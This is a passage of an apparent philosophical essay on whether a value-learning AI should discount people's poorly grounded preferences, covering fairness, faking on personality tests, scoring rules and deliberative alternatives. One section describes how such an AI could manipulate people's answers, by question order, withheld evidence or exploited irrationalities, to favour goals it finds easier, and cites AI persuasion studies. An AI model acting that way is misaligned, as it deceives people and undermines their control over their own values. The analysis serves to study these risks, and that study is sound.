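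Estlund's other objection is that educated people differ from the rest of the population in class, race and much else, and may have biases that nobody has yet identified. These biases could do enough harm to cancel out the benefit of their knowledge. Designers could correct for the differences they know about, for instance by giving educated women and educated men the same total weight as women and men have in the population. Brennan has also suggested estimating statistically how the whole public would vote if it were fully informed, which keeps every group's share the same. But Estlund argues that nobody can correct for biases they haven't noticed.

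This objection may also apply to equal weighting, since the whole public could have hidden biases too. But equal weights do not require anyone to accept that their neighbours' values count for more than their own. It is reasonable to expect designers who depart from equality to show that the favoured group is better, but they have no test that could show this for values.

### Whose weight would fall

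A study of American news readers gives some idea of which groups would have less say. In *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023) asked 500 Democrats and Republicans to judge whether 140 headlines were true and to say how confident they were. People got about 80 percent right. Democrats told true headlines from false ones better than Republicans did, men better than women, and more educated people better than less educated people. Older people did slightly better than younger people, but the difference was no longer significant when the headlines favoured each party equally.

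Suppose an AI reduced the weight of the fifth of people who did worst on such a test. If scores follow a bell curve and the gender gap is as large as Dobbs and colleagues found, the AI would discount about 25 percent of women and 15 percent of men. With politically balanced headlines, it would discount roughly 30 percent of Republicans and 10 percent of Democrats. That difference would be more than enough to change the result of a close election.

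In the full set of headlines, 54 of the 70 false ones favoured Republicans and 16 favoured Democrats. Dobbs and colleagues thought this resembled the news people really see. For fairness, they also repeated their analyses with a balanced set, and the party gap remained, so their choice of headlines doesn't fully explain it. The choice still matters, because someone designing a test that affected political power would have a strong motive to be less careful.

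The results were very different for metacognitive efficiency, the measure of how well confidence tracks accuracy. It averaged 0.86, close to the ideal of 1, and did not differ significantly by party, age, gender or education. With balanced headlines, Republicans did slightly better than Democrats, and people who identified strongly with a party did slightly better than those who did not.

A discount based on efficiency would therefore be fairer between these groups. But people can have high efficiency without being well informed. Someone could believe many false headlines, have suitable doubts about them, and still score well on efficiency. Designers who wanted to give more say to well-informed people would have to use the test with the larger group differences.

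A defender of the discount could reply that unequal results do not make a test unfair if one group really does believe more false headlines. That would be a good reply if the AI wanted to know which headlines were true. But a woman who misjudged several headlines about inflation may know exactly why she wants a quieter street, and her score is no reason for the AI to doubt her about that.

### Doubting people's word

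In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker describes how prejudice about a speaker's group can lead people to believe the speaker less than they should. One of her examples comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses this as female intuition. Fricker thinks this wrongs Marge as someone capable of knowing things, in addition to any harm that follows from people not believing her.

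Designers might say that a discount would prevent this kind of injustice. The father had no evidence that Marge was unreliable, whereas an AI would give everyone the same test and ignore gender. A careful test could also correct prejudices that people would otherwise act on. Fricker does not count an honest mistake about someone's credibility as this kind of injustice.

This is a reasonable defence of a good test, but a test can also reflect its writers' prejudices. If designers asked philosophers what counts as a good reason for a view, the AI would give high marks to people who argued like philosophers. A farmer who said he had always known the river was worth more than the factory would get a low mark, although his forty years of fishing in it might be an excellent reason for his view.

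Fricker also describes people who cannot explain their experience because their society has no concept for it. In the 1970s, a woman at Cornell University left her job because a professor kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could give only personal reasons, and officials turned her down. She and other women later came up with the term "sexual harassment". An AI that judged grounding by how well people explained themselves would have marked her view as poorly grounded before the term existed, even though the problem was a gap in the language.

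### Whether a within-person discount is fairer

A within-person discount avoids some of these objections. If the AI halves the weight of Leo's conviction and then scales his total weight back up to what it was, he still has as much say as anyone else in town. The AI doesn't rank him below his neighbours or take away part of his vote.

Leo may have a complaint about paternalism, meaning interference with someone's choices for their own good. Mill wanted extra votes for the educated, but he would have taken Leo's side. He thought the wiser person's opinion should count for more when two people share an interest, but that a person may follow his own opinion on a matter that concerns only him, however much wiser the other is. By this standard, giving the hydrologist extra votes about the river is easier to justify than giving Leo's conviction less weight in his own life.

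Defenders of the discount can point out that the AI does not stop Leo from doing anything. He can still campaign every evening, but the AI declines to reorganise his life around the campaign. Refusing to help a friend sell his guitar does not take away his freedom. But the comparison weakens as people depend more on the AI. If it manages Leo's calendar, money and messages, its refusal to help could restrict him as much as a ban would.

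The defenders' better reply is that Leo's love of music is also his own. A paternalist usually replaces a person's aims with someone else's idea of what is good for him, whereas the AI would be settling a conflict between two things Leo himself wants. This difference is real, but it does not remove the objection. Leo has already decided that the river should come first, and the AI would be reopening his decision because it doubts his judgement.

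Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) suggests when to override a person's choice and when only to warn him. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the official should only warn him. An AI that corrects Leo's false beliefs about the campaign is like the official giving a warning. Discounting Leo's view is more like pulling the man back, and there is usually plenty of time to warn Leo instead.

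A within-person discount could also treat groups unequally. Suppose the AI gives a lower g to people with little education because they do worse on its tests. Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker who accepted lower pay than the men, might hear a union organiser speak and decide that she should stop accepting it. Her wish would be new and she might find it hard to explain, so the AI would preserve much of her old acceptance. It would give more weight to the same wish in a graduate. Educated people could therefore revise their values more freely than others, who would keep more of the values that their circumstances had given them.

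Scaling up Leo's total also doesn't prevent the discount from affecting other people. With g at 0.5, the river gets about two thirds of Leo's weight instead of all of it. Suppose 300 campaigners like Leo want the town's AI to close the factory, and 250 factory workers want to keep it open. Each person has a total weight of 1, and the workers give 90 percent of theirs to their jobs. Without the discount, the campaigners win by 300 to 225. With it, support for the river falls to about 197, and the factory stays open. The AI has not discounted the workers, because wanting to keep a job is an ordinary preference and g applies only to meta-preferences. Every resident still has an equal say, but the campaigners lose because they recently changed their minds about what matters.

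## How people and AI systems could game the weights

The discount kept the factory open, so the campaigners have a strong reason to get rid of it. If the AI sets g partly by how humbly people describe themselves, they can reduce the discount without learning anything about the river. Anyone who agrees with all six statements on the general humility scale gets full marks, and one campaigner could explain this to the other 299 in a minute.

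### Faking humble answers

Psychologists have mostly studied faking in hiring, where people gain by seeming organised and calm. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland et al., 2006) pooled 33 studies comparing job applicants with other people. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. The pattern changed for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that people exaggerate the traits they think the employer wants. Viswesvaran and Ones had found larger increases, of roughly half to three-quarters of a standard deviation, in experiments where participants were told to make a good impression.

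Applicants might also really be more conscientious than other people. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* avoids this problem by pooling 20 studies that tested the same people twice, once as real applicants and once when little depended on the result. They scored moderately higher as applicants.

If a cut-off marked the lowest-scoring fifth of people, someone at the 10th percentile could get above it by exaggerating enough to raise their score by 0.45 standard deviations while others answered honestly. If everyone exaggerated equally, the ranking would stay the same, but some people are more willing to exaggerate than others, so honest people would rank lower than they should.

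Faking also makes scores less informative. In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues compared 80 pairs of samples, in which one group answered honestly and the other had a motive to fake. The scores' correlation with outcomes such as job performance was only 64 to 72 percent as strong in the group with a motive to fake. If humility scores lost as much, their correlation with grounding would fall from 0.3, already a generous guess, to about 0.2. Of every 200 people the AI marked, about 57 would then be in the worst-grounded fifth, compared with 66 at a correlation of 0.3 and 40 if the AI marked people at random.

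Researchers do not seem to have tested faking on intellectual humility scales. The closest evidence concerns honesty-humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, modesty and a lack of greed. In *A Registered Report to Disentangle the Effects of Frame of Reference* (Röhner, Degro and colleagues, 2025), 309 people answered a questionnaire honestly and also as if they were applying for a job. Their average honesty-humility score rose only from 3.74 to 3.77 out of 5, while conscientiousness rose from 3.73 to 3.88. This may not be very reassuring, because people who might not expect modesty to get them a job would soon learn that it gave their views more weight with the AI.

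People could also ask a chatbot to help them fake their answers. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT's answers with those of 100 working adults in each of two experiments. Without coaching, ChatGPT did not consistently fake better than the adults, but coaching made it better at avoiding detection by an overclaiming questionnaire, which catches people who say they recognise things that don't exist. In real hiring, *Testing After ChatGPT* (Dabdoub and Pool) found almost no change in applicants' average scores after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which suggests that applicants were not using it to cheat on a large scale. But a humility scale is so easy to fake that the campaigners would hardly need a chatbot.

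### Rewarding honest probabilities

People can easily fake their answers to a questionnaire because nobody checks them. When somebody will check the answers, an AI can score people so that they do best by saying what they really think. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The best known is the Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The penalty is the square of the difference between the probability someone stated and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

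Suppose Leo privately thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the council will pay for a filter this year. His expected penalty depends on what he says:

- If he says 60 percent, it is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
- If he says 90 percent, it is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

In general, someone who believes p and says q has an expected penalty of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Leo can't change the first part by lying, and the second part is zero only if he says what he believes. Some rules that look just as sensible don't reward honesty. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, Leo's expected penalty would be 0.48 for saying 60 percent but only 0.40 for saying 100 percent, so he would learn to exaggerate.

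The first part of the formula also rewards knowledge, since a councillor who could honestly say 95 percent would expect a penalty of less than 0.05. But it rewards predicting easy things too. If Leo could choose what to predict, he might say he was 99 percent sure he would be at the river on Saturday, and then make sure he went.

The rule also works only if nothing else depends on the answer. If the AI gave more weight to views that people sounded sure of, Leo might accept an extra penalty of 0.09 for saying 90 percent. The rule also requires the AI to find out what happened. It can check whether the council pays for the filter, but no event will settle whether Leo should care more about the river than about his friends.

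### Scoring answers without a key

Drazen Prelec, an economist and psychologist at MIT, proposed a method in 2004 for questions that have no known answer. In his Bayesian truth serum, people answer a question and also predict what percentage of the group will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = log(actual share / typical predicted share)

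The typical prediction is a geometric mean, a kind of average that suits ratios. Suppose the AI asks 100 campaigners whether they have ever doubted the campaign. Forty have, and they guess that half the group has. The other 60 have not, and they guess that 30 percent have. The typical prediction is about 37 percent for "yes" and 61 percent for "no". The actual shares are 40 percent and 60 percent, so "yes" scores 0.08 and "no" scores −0.02.

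The campaigners don't know these totals when they answer. A doubter thinks half the group has doubts and expects the others to guess lower, so he expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. A campaigner without doubts thinks 70 percent of the group has none and expects the doubters to guess lower, so she expects "no" to be surprisingly common. Both expect to do best by telling the truth, although only the doubter is right about the scores.

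In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the method on 133 people. Participants said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of which the researchers had made up. Some participants knew that the top third by truth-serum score would win $25, while others could win the same amount at random. Those with the truth-serum incentive claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up items but about as many of the real ones. This held even when the researchers also paid them ten cents for every item they said they recognised.

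The theory behind the method assumes that the group is large and that its members start with the same beliefs about it, treat their own opinions as evidence about everyone else's, and update exactly as probability theory requires. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets these conditions, though their results suggest that the method can work without them. They also note that truth-telling is only one of several stable patterns of answers, so the campaigners could try to agree on another.

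Even if the truth serum worked perfectly, it would reward people for reporting what they think, however little they know. It may make them a little more careful, since participants with the truth-serum incentive spent about a minute longer on the questionnaire. But Leo sincerely has no doubts about the campaign, and the truth serum would encourage him to say so. If all 300 campaigners wrongly believed that the factory caused most of the pollution, it would encourage them to report that too.

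### When the AI gains from its own assessment

An AI that scores people and then acts on the result may have its own reasons to prefer some scores. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong gives the example of an AI that is split evenly between two possible goals, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it has worked out that its programmer would tell it to value cakes if it asked. It doesn't ask, because it would then bake one cake, which is worth 1, whereas if it stays undecided it will cause three deaths, which it values at half of 3, or 1.5.

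The same incentive could affect how an AI sets g. Suppose the AI can give Leo 90 percent of what he wants from his friends and his music but only 20 percent of what he wants for the river. If g is 1, the river has all the weight, and the AI expects to achieve 0.20 of his goals overall. If g is 0.5, the river has about two thirds of the weight, and the AI expects to achieve about 0.44. An AI that cared about this overall figure could more than double it by deciding that Leo was ignorant. If the river were the easier goal, the AI would have a reason to call him well informed.

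The AI could do this without saying anything false. Armstrong suggests that an AI could question people when they are tired, use ambiguous words, or pick examples that lead towards the answer it wants. He uses the trolley problem as one illustration. The order of the cases affects even philosophers' answers, so an AI could easily influence people by choosing the order. It could also choose what to teach them. A hydrologist's report might give Leo good reasons for his view and raise g, so an AI that wanted a low g could avoid mentioning the report.

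An AI that assesses how well grounded people's views are also learns where their judgement is weak. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) argues that knowing people's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowing what they value. To get its way, an AI that knows only people's preferences has to offer them something they want, but one that knows only their irrationalities can exploit those without giving them anything.

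A simulation illustrates this with a system that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day, aiming to get the user to watch to the end. Users are more likely to finish a video if it suits their preferences or uses tricks that exploit their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. A system given information about both preferences and irrationalities succeeded about 77 percent of the time, but left users worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4. A system that chose the video each user would most enjoy succeeded only about 46 percent of the time, but its users scored about +3. Systems that started with information about only preferences or only irrationalities were equally good at getting people to watch. The one that started with irrationalities did more harm at first, but the two became more alike as they learned.

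The result depends partly on Gorman and Armstrong's assumption that users got nothing from the tricks. But the concern applies directly to grounding scores. To set g for Leo, an AI might record that he accepts welcome facts too easily and becomes more certain after campaign meetings. That record would be very useful to anyone who wanted to sell him something or turn him against the campaign.

### How far conversation can shift views

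An AI could also change Leo's views and then measure them accurately. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, points out that most people would object to brainwashing but see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation. If an AI became persuasive enough, such a conversation could be brainwashing. People's approval of the conversation would then be a poor guide, because they would not have understood what it could do.

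Current models are much less powerful than that, but they do change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved people's agreement by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. In one of the three studies, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

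Personalising the arguments made surprisingly little difference, adding less than one point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An AI could therefore give Leo more false beliefs while making him feel better informed.

More recent models also persuade well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven leading models shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models changed people's opinions and how they would divide a budget. Recognising the bias did little to protect them.

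In these experiments, people agreed to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For eight weeks, some people's assistant argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into conversation. This moved their views by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group about ten times as much (0.36).

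The main reason seems to be that basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to encourage it, 40 percent of the people with the persuasive assistant never saw it mentioned.

This is reassuring about everyday chatbots, but less so about an AI that learns values. Such an AI has to ask Leo about his friends and the river, so it would have many opportunities to influence him. In an experiment more like this situation, the team paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which was told to present social media either positively or in a balanced way. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

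An effect of that size would not turn Leo against the campaign. It might matter if it accumulated over years of conversations, though the weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no clear sign that it was growing. Leo may also be harder to move than most participants, since Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled views about it.

### Who decides what counts as ignorance

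Even an AI with no stake in the result would apply a standard that somebody else had written. Suppose a company sells an assistant that people talk to for three hours a day, and a woman decides that she should want to talk to it less. Her wish is new and she can't explain it well, so under many definitions of grounding it would get a low g, and the AI would preserve much of her habit. The company could bring this about without lying about her, simply by choosing a definition that gives little weight to a vague feeling that something is wrong.

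Governments have used tests of knowledge in this way. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 required voters to read any section of it, understand the section when it was read to them, or give a "reasonable interpretation" of it. Local registrars chose the section and judged the answer, so they could give a white man an easy sentence and a Black man a hard one. Louisiana adopted a literacy test in 1898 but exempted men who had been able to vote at the start of 1867, along with their sons and grandsons. Almost no Black men in Louisiana could vote at that time. According to the historian C. Vann Woodward, the number of Black voters registered in the state fell from more than 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904, although property requirements and a poll tax also contributed. Congress suspended literacy tests in most of the South in 1965 and permanently banned them nationwide in 1975.

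An AI could apply a test more consistently than the registrars did. But "reasonable interpretation" was useful to them because it was vague, and "well grounded" is vague too. A government that wanted to keep the factory open could define a well-grounded view of the river as one that took proper account of jobs, and the AI would then apply that definition to everyone.

### Safeguards and their limits

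Designers could publish the questions, the scoring and the formula for g before anyone knows whose weight they will reduce, and promise not to change them after seeing the results. This would stop a government from adjusting the test when the campaigners started to win. It would not help if the measure was biased from the beginning, as Mississippi's was. A fixed questionnaire also gives people time to learn the answers, so designers might keep a large pool of questions and draw a new set each time.

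They could also separate the assessor from the AI that pursues the goal. One system would estimate g and gain nothing from a high or low result, and another would act on the weights. Only the assessor would keep the record of Leo's weak points. The second system could not declare Leo ignorant, but it could still talk to him every day before the assessor tested him. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, the system that started with knowledge of only people's preferences gradually learned their irrationalities from what they watched. The second system could learn Leo's the same way. If one company trained both systems, it could build the same bias into each.

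Armstrong proposes a condition, conservation of expected ethics, that could help limit the influence of those conversations. Nothing the AI does may change its expectation of how likely each goal is to be correct. It can still learn from answers that surprise it, but it can't choose a question on the basis of which goal it knows the answer will favor. He shows that the condition must also hold given any particular fact, since an AI could otherwise avoid learning how its goals relate to what is easy.

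This condition is hard to apply to g, because teaching someone is supposed to improve their grounding. If the AI gives Leo the hydrologist's report, it can predict that his view will become better grounded, so a rule against predictable changes in g would forbid the AI from teaching him. Designers could apply the rule only to estimates of how well grounded Leo's view was on a particular date. The AI could then teach him after that date, but the designers would need another way to tell whether it was choosing the facts fairly. Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent, which gains nothing by encouraging or preventing a change in its goal. Such an agent would have no motive to steer Leo, but a conversation with it could still influence him by accident.

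People could also have a right to see their scores and appeal against them. The woman who has worked on the river for twenty years could point out that the AI had mistaken her experience for stubbornness. But knowing how the scoring works makes faking easier. König and Jansen (2017), in *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?*, asked 187 Swiss management assistants to take a personality test as if applying for a job. Half of them first read a short explanation that testers average the answers for each trait. This group exaggerated more than the others on three of the five traits, although few gave the most flattering answer every time.

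How much this matters depends on what the AI measures. If Leo finds out that it will test him on the sources of the river's pollution, he can raise his score by learning about them, which is what the test is for. But he can raise his score on a humility scale just by changing his answers, once he knows that it rewards humble ones. A published test of facts is therefore safer than a published humility scale, as long as the questions are too varied to memorise.

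Appeals favour people who have time and argue well, and these people may already have scored well for the same reasons. A language model could help Jayamma write an appeal, but it could also help someone with no case. If the company or government that wrote the definition also decides the appeals, it can use the same definition to reject them. An independent panel would need its own standard for when a person knows enough about how they want to change.

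## Ways to deal with ignorance without scoring the person

An AI can address Leo's ignorance without first deciding how ignorant he is. It could check the facts his view depends on, or tell him more and ask him again. Approaches like these produce no score for anyone to fake or appeal against, but each still relies on some idea of what makes a view well grounded.

### Checking the conditions people attach to their views

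Armstrong generally thinks of meta-preferences as conditional, even when people state them without conditions. A woman who says she wants to become an anarchist may mean that she wants to if anarchism would help people flourish. The AI could then study whether anarchism would do that instead of studying her, and it wouldn't matter much that she knew no economics.

This works best when a view rests on a false belief, because a fact can settle whether the condition holds. It works less well when someone doesn't understand the change they want. If Leo's condition is that he will be happy with a life devoted to the river, the AI has to predict how that life would change him, and his happiness could be as weak a guide as the vampire's.

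The AI also has some freedom to decide what the condition is. Someone who loves chocolate could equally say that she loves delicious things and finds chocolate delicious. To drop Leo's conviction, the AI could probably find some condition that had failed, such as the campaign being popular, even if he would happily campaign alone. It would be safer to have Leo state his conditions before the AI checks any of them.

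The riskiest condition people can set for changing their values is that an argument convinces them. Many people would say they want to accept a philosophical position if given a very good argument for it. Armstrong warns that wanting to believe any long theory that sounds convincing would remove most limits on an AI's influence, because the AI could choose a theory and spend hours making it sound right. He suggests that this wish might cancel itself out, because many incompatible theories can sound convincing, but that helps only if the person hears more than one.

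His agenda therefore accepts a condition only if it could be met by a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person. This rule also excludes some good arguments, because a person may need a long book to see what is wrong with how they live. To let in only the good arguments, an AI would need its own standard for telling them from merely persuasive ones.

### Asking short questions

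Armstrong prefers short streams of information because of how he finds out what people want. A question can bring out a preference that someone was not thinking about, just as a translator who cannot list everything she knows about a language can find the right word when she sees the sentence. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he defines a hypothetical as a short event, such as an email or a question from a friend, that makes someone picture a situation and judge it, whether or not they answer.

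The AI considers how the person would react to each event in a given period, perhaps a week, if that event came first, before the others had influenced them. It would have to estimate nearly all these reactions, since nobody could live through every version of the week. Some questions should be new to the person, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. The aim is to learn what the person would think on first meeting the problem, not what they would think if they were cleverer.

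Armstrong (2019) expects a person's answers to hypothetical questions to contradict each other. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, he imagines asking someone what they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the question mentions that the violin is handmade. The AI could take the average, or it could ask whether the person really values handmade things or just likes the word. The person's own meta-preferences should help it decide.

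*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* has a similar example about liposuction. Someone with no view on it will oppose it if the description begins "lazy people can cheat by", and accept it if the description begins "efficient people can optimise by". Armstrong's method averages a value's weight over possible futures, so a view that depends on which description someone hears first would get only a moderate weight, without anyone rating the person who holds it.

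In practice, Armstrong thinks an AI could ask only one or two questions about the violin before the questions changed the person's attitude to it. One reader objected that opinions usually become more valid as people think longer, so the first answers might be the unreliable ones. A man who thinks about the violin by himself may well reach a better answer, but there is less reason to trust his answer after forty questions that an AI has chosen.

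Asking people short questions protects them from pressure by the AI and reveals views that change with the wording. It does little about other kinds of poor grounding, because people are least likely to notice a false belief or imagine a new life in detail when they first react. The method also relies on consistent answers reflecting views people really hold, but a church or party can teach people to answer consistently.

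### Informing people and asking again

If people know too little about a question, the obvious remedy is to tell them more, which deliberative polling does with groups. According to Colorado Politics (2026), James Fishkin of Stanford University began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first such poll in the United Kingdom in 1994. The organisers question a representative sample of people, who don't have to pass a test to take part. They then give the participants balanced information, have them discuss the issues with trained moderators, and ask the same questions again.

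*How Polarized is America . . . Really?*, by Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a 2019 poll called America in One Room. The poll brought together 523 registered voters from 47 states for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered the same poll questions without the discussions.

In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe large shifts away from partisan positions. For example, Democrats' support for automatically enrolling people in a more generous version of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, fell from 70 to 56 percent. Political Science Now reports that after the weekend of deliberation, Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose by 14.

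People who began at 0 or 10, the ends of the scale, were more likely to change their positions. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to reason with Leo, but the discussions may not have caused all of the change. Someone who starts at 10 can only move down, and some people who choose 10 one day will choose 8 on another.

The changes in policy views also seem to have faded. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that participants went back to their old views, although they became more likely to engage in civil society. The follow-up study *America in One Room* reports that such discussions reduced polarisation in three national experiments, so the immediate effect looks fairly reliable.

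If Leo softened his view over a weekend and hardened it again by the spring, an AI would have to decide which view to use. He might have forgotten what he learned, in which case the weekend's view was better grounded. But he might instead have gone along with a friendly group and returned to his own opinion when he got home.

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont asks why people who did not take part in such discussions should accept the results. One reply is that the results represent what the whole public would think under good conditions. An AI could similarly predict what Leo would say after a weekend of discussion and use that prediction instead of his actual view. This would save time, but Leo could fairly complain that the AI had replaced his view with one he never adopted.

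Most people will not spend a weekend with hundreds of strangers to help an AI learn their values, so the AI would more often have to help them reflect alone. *Thinking about Believing* (O'Leary and Fletcher, 2024) tested one way to do this with 155 students. The students rated on a six-point scale how much they agreed that scientists should be able to modify human DNA, then read a short passage arguing against their own view. One group explained how the passage compared with their beliefs and what was convincing about it. The other group answered questions about its grammar and style.

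Of the students who reflected on their beliefs, 43 percent moved towards the passage, compared with 35 percent of the grammar group. The average shifts were 0.82 and 0.47 points. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), so deeper reflection may help a little or not at all. More than half of the students did not move. O'Leary and Fletcher measured the change straight after the exercise, so it is unclear whether it lasted or whether some students had guessed what the researchers wanted.

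Students with strong opinions changed about as much as students with weak ones. The students had also completed a 52-item questionnaire about how well they monitor and control their own thinking, but their scores did not predict who would change. An AI would have learned more by showing them the passage than by scoring them.

However, people can change their minds without becoming better informed. The passage against gene editing prompted students to imagine the Nazis with the technology. Someone who changed their mind after reading it may have learned about a real risk or just reacted to the image.

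Information and discussion can correct false beliefs and show whether a view survives some kinds of reflection. A former campaigner could tell Leo what ten years of single-minded work did to her marriage, though she could not show him what it would do to his life. Good moderators can also reduce pressure from other participants. But the organisers still have to decide which information is balanced and when people have heard enough, and these decisions require a view of what counts as good grounding.

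### Letting people judge which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, leave more of that judgement to the participants. They developed a method for deciding which values should guide a chatbot, and tried it with 500 people representative of Americans by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and discussed with a chatbot what an AI should take into account when answering it.

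The chatbot was meant to get past slogans. If someone said that abortion was murder, it might ask about a similar choice they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then summarised the answers on a card, which the participant could edit. The cards left out anything that was only a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open, but they value a place where they can talk closely. About 97 percent of participants ended up with a card.

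Next, a language model wrote short stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other things that matter. When most people agreed that a change made the person wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

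Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values. Suppose ten people say that value A is wiser than value B, and six say that value D is wiser than A. A simple vote count would put A first, by ten to six. With PageRank, D also inherits the support that A received, so D comes first. The researchers compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know, and then asking those people the same question.

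Values from people with relevant experience could rise this way without anyone naming experts. After the trial, the researchers searched for conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. They found 60, and the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22 percent of them. As the researchers added votes from more participants, this value rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The women's votes counted the same as everyone else's, so other participants had apparently recognised a good idea that they might not have thought of themselves.

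That result is promising, but it concerns one value in one scenario, and 22 percent of 60 conversations is only about 13. The participants' approval is better established. 89.1 percent of them felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their value had ended up in a fair position. But people can approve of a process that has reached a poor answer.

The stories are the weakest part of the method. The language model wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people. It would be useful to reverse a story and check whether readers still think the person became wiser.

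The interviews may reduce the influence of slogans and political pressure, and the voting lets people learn from those with first-hand experience. But the method cannot correct a mistake that most participants share. It depends on people recognising wisdom when they see it, which most of Bentham's contemporaries probably would not have done.

### Keeping track of how values change

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea behind the moral graph into a broader research programme. Its lead contributors include all three creators of the moral graph, so it isn't independent support for the method. The paper argues that a list of preferences records what someone chose but not why. If a woman puts her career before her relationships, the list looks the same whether she is ambitious or her family pressured her.

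They call for "thick models of value", which would describe values in enough detail for an AI to tell a change someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. The AI could exclude things that people want only as a means, check that a value came from dealing with real situations, or ask whether the value is useful to many people in many circumstances. It could also accept a new value only if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. By that test, Leo's concern for the river might be an improvement if he had never thought about the river before, but his decision to care about nothing else would create new omissions.

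Thick models are meant to address views that come from pressure, which most other approaches struggle to detect. But Edelman and colleagues describe these models as still mostly theoretical, and one of their open questions is how to tell whether an AI is giving people real moral help or subtly manipulating them. The models also need a theory of what counts as an improvement, which is much of what an AI would need to set g.

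*Constructive Alignment* treats changing preferences as something an AI will influence whatever it does, and proposes five limits on that influence:

- The AI should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person should not strongly regret the result when they look back on it.
- The AI should not shift their preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some reference policy.
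- It should not increase the factual errors behind their preferences.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran present these limits as a mathematical sketch, which they have not tested. They leave open how much conflict or regret is too much and which reference policy to use.

The first two limits would not protect Leo well. A man who cares about only one thing has little inner conflict, and if his conversion succeeds he will probably approve of it afterwards. The limit on the AI's influence would stop the AI from hurrying him into the campaign or quickly talking him out of it, but would not stop his fellow campaigners from doing either. Someone also has to decide which changes are good. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing a person with how they would be without the AI is not enough when their existing preferences reflect addiction or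 discrimination, as they do for the man who wants to quit heroin and for Marta.

### Waiting before irreversible changes

To keep options open, the AI could act immediately on any wish whose effects the person can undo, but wait before helping with anything they can't undo. Consumer law works a little like this. In the United Kingdom, people can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, and the shop doesn't test how well they understood what they were buying.

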